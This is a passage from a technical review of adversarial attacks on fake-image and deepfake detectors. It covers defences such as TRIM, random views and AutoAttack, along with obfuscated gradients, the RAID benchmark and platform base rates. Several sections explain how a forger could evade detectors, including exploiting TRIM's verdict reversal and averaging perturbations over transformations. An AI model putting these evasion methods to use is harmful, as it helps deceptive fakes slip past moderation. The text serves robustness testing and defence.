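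| Attacked images | Linear layer | EFFORT | EFFORT, after JPEG quality 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's contest fakes | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Other generated images | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Face swaps | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Face reenactments | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

At JPEG quality 70 the figure for face swaps was 0.47, no better than guessing, and none of the filters they tried recovered a usable signal at that quality or below. This is a serious limit for a platform that sees pictures after compression. Mavali and colleagues' attack with random resizing still worked after compression at quality 50, so an attack can survive compression that prevents this test from detecting it.

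An earlier method of theirs had already failed on compressed images. They cropped each image in three ways, recorded how the scores of eight detectors changed, and trained a classifier on the 24 changes. It separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.981. But on the contest's test images, it wrongly flagged 87% of those with an estimated JPEG quality below 50, because recompression changes the scores much as an attack does.

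Another attempt measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of typical real and fake images. In a pilot with 100 images of each kind, it separated attacked images perfectly. On the full contest data, it detected none of the team's 1,002 attacked fakes because the wider range of images had changed the scale of the distances. The median filter avoids this problem because it compares each image only with itself.

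It is unclear why EFFORT works best. Kim and colleagues had expected the detectors that change CLIP least to give the strongest signal, but one that changes about 1% of CLIP's weights did worse than one that retrains all of them. They warn that an attack designed against EFFORT might defeat both its verdict and the filter test, but they didn't try one.

### Flipping a suspicious verdict

Kim and colleagues' method only flags attacked images. TRIM, the defence proposed by Zhang and colleagues, also corrects the detector's answer. It can do this because fake detection has only two possible answers, so if the detector's answer is wrong, the other one is right. TRIM needs no training and works in two steps.

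1. Compute the entropy of the detector's answer, H = −Σ p · ln p, where p is the probability of each class. The entropy is close to 0 when the detector is nearly certain and 0.69 when it is undecided. If H falls outside a chosen range, reverse the verdict and stop.
2. Otherwise, blur the picture, crop and resize it at random, and sometimes mirror it. Run the detector again. If the two answers differ by more than a chosen threshold, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, reverse the original verdict. If not, keep it.

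The range has an upper and a lower limit because white-box attacks tend to push a picture far past the threshold, where the detector is unusually certain, while attacks without gradients tend to stop near the threshold, where it is unusually uncertain. The second step catches attacks that stay inside the range. For example, if the probability of "real" falls from 0.95 to 0.20 after blurring, the divergence is 1.34, but if it falls only to 0.90, the divergence is 0.02.

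Zhang and colleagues had first tried simply using the answer after blurring, but some attacked images still passed as real.

The results on GenImage show the cost on unattacked images and the accuracy under six attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack was the hardest for three of the four detectors, and AutoAttack was the hardest for FreqNet:

| Detector | Clean, before | Clean, with TRIM | Average of six attacks | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
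|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 95.5% | 89.6% | 86.7% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| UnivFD | 91.8% | 85.2% | 83.9% | 60.3% | 72.0% |
| FreqNet | 95.8% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 73.1% | 48.0% |
| NPR | 95.4% | 92.0% | 93.5% | 75.9% | 90.1% |

On ProGAN, the defence lowered accuracy on unattacked images by at most 3.5 points, and accuracy under attack averaged 92.0% over the four detectors. The next best defence in the comparison averaged 58.1%.

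The accuracy lost on clean images matters because most images uploaded to a platform are not perturbed. With TRIM, CNNSpot loses 5.9 points on clean GenImage images and gains 83 points on attacked ones. TRIM therefore raises its overall accuracy only if more than about 7% of the images are attacked.

With TRIM, a CNNSpot detector trained on ProGAN and tested on the new generators in GenImage correctly classified 54.8% of unattacked images, barely better than guessing, but 100% of images attacked with PGD. A forger would therefore do better not to attack the image. TRIM succeeds on attacked images because PGD pushes every fake towards a confident "real" and every photograph towards a confident "fake", so reversing the verdict gives the right label even when the detector can't tell the unattacked images apart.

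A forger who knows about TRIM could also make the detector more confident in its correct verdict, so that TRIM reverses it. Suppose TRIM reverses any verdict with an entropy below 0.01, and the toy detector gives a fake a logit of +1. An ordinary attack at 8/255 lowers the logit to −8.4, where the entropy is about 0.002, and TRIM correctly restores "fake". If the forger instead raises the logit to +10.4, the entropy is about 0.0003, and TRIM changes a correct "fake" into "real". Zhang and colleagues tested attacks meant to get around the entropy check, which the next section examines, but none pushed the detector towards the correct answer.

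If a detector reverses its verdict on suspicious pictures, a forger can alter a fake until the detector confidently labels it "fake". The detector would then reverse that verdict to "real". Sending suspicious pictures to a human moderator instead would prevent this, but moderators would also have to review clean images that look suspicious.

### Judging several random views

TRIM's second step compares the detector's outputs on two versions of a picture. A detector can instead average its outputs over several random versions, so that an attacker can't know exactly which pixels the detector will receive. *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (Fatima, Khan and Behzad, 2025) combines this averaging with a mild form of adversarial training that uses ordinary edits instead of gradients.

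They use six types of edit: JPEG recompression, slight warping, removing noise and adding artificial grain, smoothing the seams around a face, small changes in brightness curves, and the re-encoding that social apps apply. For each training image, they pick three types at random, make one version with each, and train on the version with the highest loss. Xia and colleagues proposed something similar as future work. To classify a new picture, the detector makes three copies with slightly different cropping, brightness and JPEG alignment, and averages their logits.

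On 118 photographs and 122 fakes, the detector's AUC was 1.000 both without edits and under each of the six types of edit. Added grain was the hardest, with an accuracy of 94.2% at a threshold of 0.5. With a stricter threshold chosen on separate validation images, the detector misclassified two of the 240 images with added grain.

These results provide little evidence about the defence itself. The test used the same six edits as the training, and the AUC was perfect in every case, so the results can't show what the random views contributed. The paper attributes better-calibrated confidence to them but includes no table for the detector without them. The improvement it reports for added grain comes from moving the threshold.

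Random views are supposed to make gradient attacks harder, but Fatima and colleagues did not run one. They cite an earlier study of ordinary image recognition in which random cropping, compression and similar steps blocked roughly 60% of strong attacks when the attacker had partial knowledge of the system and 90% when the attacker had none. An attacker who knows about the random views can compute a perturbation that works on average over many of them, as the attacker in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* does for screenshots and resizing.

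Such an attacker can beat the toy detector at 8/255 even if, after a random crop, only 60% of the perturbation's values still push against the weights they meet. The logit falls by 9.4 × (2 × 0.6 − 1) ≈ 1.9, which takes a fake from +1 to −0.9, so the detector misses it. Averaging three views doesn't change this, because the perturbation lowers the logit in all of them. At 1/255 the drop would be only about 0.24, and the detector would still catch the fake. Random views may therefore stop an attacker who doesn't expect them or who keeps to very small changes, but a developer shouldn't count on them against one who has read the detector's code.

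## Testing whether a hardened detector is really harder to fool

To find out whether a detector has become harder to fool, its developer has to attack it again. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that the developer of a defence has to argue that no attack can succeed, since a single successful attack is enough to break it. It makes sense to run the least demanding tests first, because a detector that fails one of them doesn't need the more demanding ones.

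1. Measure clean accuracy on generators the detector trained on and on new ones, with photographs and fakes counted separately. The sign of failure is a drop towards 50%, or a detector that gives nearly every picture the same answer.
2. Compute fresh attacks on the hardened detector's own weights. If the old attacks fail and fresh ones succeed, the detector has only learned to recognise old noise.
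3. Strengthen the attack with more steps, several random starts and different step sizes, and count a picture as fooled if any run succeeds. If accuracy keeps falling, the earlier figure was too high.
4. Run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A result far below the PGD result means that PGD was failing.
5. Design an attack against the defence itself, averaging over any randomness in it. A large drop here means that the defence relied on the attacker's ignorance.
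6. Try attacks built on other detectors, and attacks that only query this one. They should do no better than the white-box attacks. If they do, the white-box attacks were broken.
7. Blur, shrink and compress the attacked pictures, and compare them with unattacked pictures that went through the same processing. The attack should also plan for the processing, since a perturbation that compression destroys reveals little about the detector.
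8. Push real photographs towards "fake" and measure how far the false positive rate rises. An average over real and fake pictures can hide this.

The step size matters in the third test. Eddoubi and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps at a budget of 8/255 on ensembles of detectors that left out the target. The target's AUC fell by 65% on average with steps of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 40% with steps of 0.05, which is more than the whole budget.

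### When the attack gets no useful signal

Gradient masking can make a weak defence look strong. When it occurs, adversarial examples exist near the input, but the gradients don't help the attacker find them. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" when the design of the defence causes it.

The toy linear detector can show the effect without any defence. Multiplying all its weights and its constant by 20 leaves every verdict the same, but a fake with a logit of +1 now gets +20. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right answer, and here 1 − p is about two billionths. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, p rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, so PGD never changes the image. A developer would record perfect robustness. Yet a change of 1/255 in the right direction lowers the logit by 23.6 and fools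 the detector, as it did before the scaling.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes, and each has a remedy:

- Some defences include a step without a usable gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. The attacker runs this step normally when computing the score, but treats it as if it left the picture unchanged when computing the gradient. This works because the step's output is close to its input.
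- Some defences are random, so one gradient describes only one draw. The attacker averages the gradients over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.
- Some defences run a long loop, such as a network that cleans the picture over many rounds, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

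"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the other two defences, held up.

Five signs suggest that a defence is hiding its gradients:

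- A one-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- Attacks without the weights work better than attacks with them.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The second sign is the most informative in practice. An attacker who has the weights can always submit an image that fooled a surrogate, so a white-box attack that does worse than a transferred one can't be the strongest available. The third sign has already appeared, when an unlimited Carlini-Wagner attack mostly failed against the detector with RobustCLIP features.

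A detector that shows none of the signs may still have obfuscated gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) note that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, and argue that it doesn't cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said the list might be incomplete.

### AutoAttack

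*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test designed not to depend on the skill of whoever runs it. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and a detector counts as fooled on a picture if any one of them succeeds.

The first is Auto-PGD with the ordinary training loss. The user doesn't have to choose a step size. The attack starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If too few steps since the last check have raised the loss, it halves the step size and goes back to the best picture found so far.

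The second is Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃).

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 20 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the trick with the toy detector no longer works. The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest change that fools the detector. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per picture.

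Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model still had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss but 0% with the ratio loss. Its designers had reported 31.4%.

For defences that use randomness, Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each step. Croce and Hein leave out FAB for these defences because it stops so close to the threshold that a slightly different random draw can make the attack fail.

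AutoAttack has to be changed before it can test a fake-image detector. Its ratio loss needs at least three classes, and the version in the standard set needs four, but a detector has only "real" and "fake". A developer has to substitute another loss, such as the difference between the two logits, and check that the attack works. Some published figures suggest that it doesn't always. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, UnivFD, after PGD training on GenImage, was right on 0.7% of images under ordinary PGD and 23% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack includes an improved PGD and should lower accuracy at least as much. We would therefore treat AutoAttack as one attack among several and report the lowest accuracy over all of them. Croce and Hein also describe it as a minimum test.

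### Attacking the defence itself

By 2020 most papers on new defences included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen such defences from leading conferences and got past all of them using only well-known techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack from an older paper without adapting it to the new defence.

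Their own attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. They attacked the whole defence at once, including any filtering before the detector, and added complications only when plain gradient descent failed. They also checked that the loss was consistent, meaning that a higher loss always gives a better attack. Otherwise, even a perfect search may end at a picture that the defence catches.

Tests of defences that try to spot attacked pictures have often used a feature adversary. The attacker picks an ordinary image of the other class and changes the picture until its features inside the network match that image's. Against a fake-image detector, this would mean giving a fake the internal features of a particular real photograph. A check based only on those features would then have little to detect.

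Demchenko and colleagues attack fake detectors that rely on reconstruction error, and they expect the attack to work on future detectors built around the same step. They doubt that it would fool trained classifiers, and they leave finding a single perturbation that fools both kinds of detector to future work. A platform that ran both kinds would need to be tested against such a perturbation.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. This makes it harder to compare many detectors, and it probably explains why so few papers on fake detection include a good adaptive attack.

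### What the DUMB tests leave unproved

In the DUMB experiment, Serrano and colleagues cut the success of same-design attacks from 85.7% to 1.1%. The experiment covers the first test well. They report clean AUC on the training collection and on Celeb-DF, and they test transfer thoroughly, with 1,920 separate evaluations.

Serrano and colleagues didn't run the second test, because they built all 30 attacked test sets on the original detectors rather than the hardened ones. Their PGD attack ran for four steps from one random start. They chose four steps because that was enough to reach the edge of the perturbation budget, but an attack can reach the edge without finding the best point there.

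The work required may explain the omission. Eleven training strategies and five designs give 55 hardened detectors, and attacking each with three methods on two collections would take 330 attacked test sets instead of 30. Attacking only the detectors trained with the best strategy would be a quicker check.

In one of their results, FGSM was a more effective attack than PGD after PGD training. That would be a sign of hidden gradients if the attacks had been computed on the detector under test. They weren't, so the result can't settle whether the gradients are hidden.

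The experiment also does not show what happens when a forger trains a surrogate using the same published recipe. Serrano and colleagues leave adaptive strategies and media compression to future work.

### What TRIM's adaptive tests leave unproved

Zhang and colleagues test TRIM, the defence that reverses suspicious verdicts, against two attacks they call adaptive. One is PGD at 1/255 instead of 8/255, and the other is the Carlini-Wagner attack with no margin (κ = 0). Both are meant to keep the detector's confidence looking normal so that the entropy check detects nothing.

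The attacks got past the entropy check. With that check alone, CNNSpot was right on 34.8% of attacked ProGAN images under the first attack and 4.0% under the second. Adding TRIM's second check, which compares the detector's verdicts before and after random processing, raised these figures to 92.1% and 90.8%. With both checks, the worst results were for UnivFD on GenImage, at about 58% under either attack.

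The claim of robustness thus rests on the second check, which the attacks didn't target. Neither attack averaged its gradients over the blurring, cropping and mirroring or tried to keep the two verdicts close. For FreqNet and NPR, the only processing is mirroring, applied every time rather than at random, so an attacker would only have to fool the detector on a picture and its mirror image.

The toy fake from the earlier examples has a logit of −8.4 after an attack at 8/255, and a cropped copy has a logit of −0.9 if the perturbation is designed to survive cropping. The entropy for the uncropped image is 0.002, well inside the range Zhang and colleagues set for CNNSpot. The divergence between the two predictions is 0.34, and TRIM flags an image only when the divergence is above 1, so it would let the fake pass as real.

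The entropy check also gives attackers an easier route. For CNNSpot, TRIM reverses any verdict with an entropy above 0.1, which corresponds to less than about 98% confidence. Without TRIM, an attacker whose fake has a logit of +6 has to push the logit below 0, which takes a change of 6/255 per value in the toy detector. With TRIM, a change of 2/255 is enough. It lowers the logit to 3.6, so the detector still classifies the image as fake with 97% confidence, and TRIM then changes the verdict to "real". The same rule would label as fake a genuine photograph that the detector rated 97% likely to be real.

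This is a calculation from the published settings, and real detectors may behave differently. No later paper seems to have attacked TRIM, so nobody has shown that it fails. We expect its accuracy would fall sharply under an attack on both checks at once.

### RAID, a fixed set of attacked images

RAID provides images that have already been attacked, which saves testers the effort of building their own attacks. Eddoubi and colleagues started with 4,800 photographs from the LAION web collection and made a matching fake of each photograph with each of four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd IF. They then attacked all 24,000 images at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 with PGD, Auto-PGD and the Common Weakness Attack (CWA), which is designed to transfer. This produced 216,000 attacked images.

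Each attack raised the average loss of seven detectors at once: CNNSpot, Corvi, UnivFD, RINE, both versions of DRCT, and a network that judges patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Four did badly on the unattacked pictures, so the researchers retrained those four first.

All seven detectors had an AUC of 0.05 or lower when attacked directly at 16/255. To test transfer, the researchers attacked six detectors at a time, and the AUC of the one left out fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. Attacks built on a single surrogate transferred much less reliably. For example, perturbations built on UnivFD left Corvi with an AUC of 0.93.

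They then tried the finished PGD images on nine detectors that had played no part in making them. These are the AUCs of six:

| Detector | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Linear layer on CoDE | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
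| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Every detector got worse, but by very different amounts. Effort's small drop doesn't show much robustness, because it was already weak on these pictures before the attack. In a separate control on the seven ensemble detectors, random noise within the same limits lowered the AUC by 10% to 16% of its original value, while the attack lowered it by 65% to 87%, so ordinary loss of image quality explains only a small part of the damage. In a small test on 50 fakes, the attack cut the accuracy of the commercial detector Sightengine from 66% to 0% and that of HIVE from 60% to 44%.

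Failing on RAID is strong evidence against a detector, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is robust. The DINOv2 row shows a respectable AUC of 0.76 at 8/255, but Musso and colleagues used a white-box attack with the same budget to reduce the AUC of a similar detector on DINOv2 features to 0.32.

The choice of attack also matters. When the researchers left CNNSpot out of the ensemble at a perturbation budget of 8/255, PGD reduced its AUC by 54% and CWA by 94%. The main results use the PGD images, so a developer who wants the hardest version should use the CWA images at the two smaller budgets.

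A developer can also train on a fixed set, and the detector may then learn to recognise the noise of those seven surrogates, as with any stored attack. RAID's perturbations aren't designed to survive processing. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the 16/255 attack removed 45% of UnivFD's AUC instead of 87%, and a developer could mistake the smaller loss for robustness. RAID alters both photographs and fakes, so its AUCs don't show whether fakes passed as real or real pictures were flagged as fake. At 32/255 the pictures have a mean SSIM of only 0.47, so a detector's failure there may matter little to a forger who cares how the picture looks.

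We think RAID is most useful as an early screen between the first and second tests. A detector that fails it can go back for retraining without further testing.

### A million uploads

Accuracy on a balanced test set can hide an attack's effect on a platform. Suppose people upload 1,000,000 pictures and, as in the first section's example, 1% are fake and the detector wrongly flags 5% of real photographs. The third row of the table assumes that forgers perturb only one fake in ten. The last row is a hypothetical hardened detector that catches 60% of attacked fakes but wrongly flags 8% of real photographs.

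| Situation | Fakes caught | Photographs flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, 90% detection | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| Attacks cut detection to 20% | 2,000 | 49,500 | 3.9% |
| One fake in ten attacked | 8,300 | 49,500 | 14.4% |
| Hardened detector, all fakes attacked | 6,000 | 79,200 | 7.0% |

When every fake is attacked, the platform misses 8,000 fakes instead of 1,000. The number of alarms falls only from 58,500 to 51,500, because most of them were already false. Someone watching the daily total of alarms might not notice that the detector was catching far fewer fakes.

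The hardened detector does better than the ordinary one under full attack and worse otherwise. If it caught 85% of unattacked fakes, only 9.7% of the pictures it flagged on a day without attacks would be fake, compared with 15.4% before hardening. Moderators would have to review 87,700 pictures instead of 58,500.

The false positive rate matters most in this table. Carlini and Farid set their threshold at a 5% false positive rate, which they called high given how rare fakes are. With a stricter threshold that flags 0.1% of real photographs and still catches 70% of fakes, 88% of alarms would be correct. Hardening that keeps detection high only at a loose threshold is therefore of little use to such a platform. Developers should report robust detection rates at a low false positive rate as well as AUC.

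Attacks on genuine photographs barely change the platform's total number of false alarms. If someone alters 1,000 real pictures of a protest and the detector flags half of them, it raises 450 more false alarms than usual, an increase of less than 1%. Developers therefore have to measure the false positive rate on attacked photographs separately.
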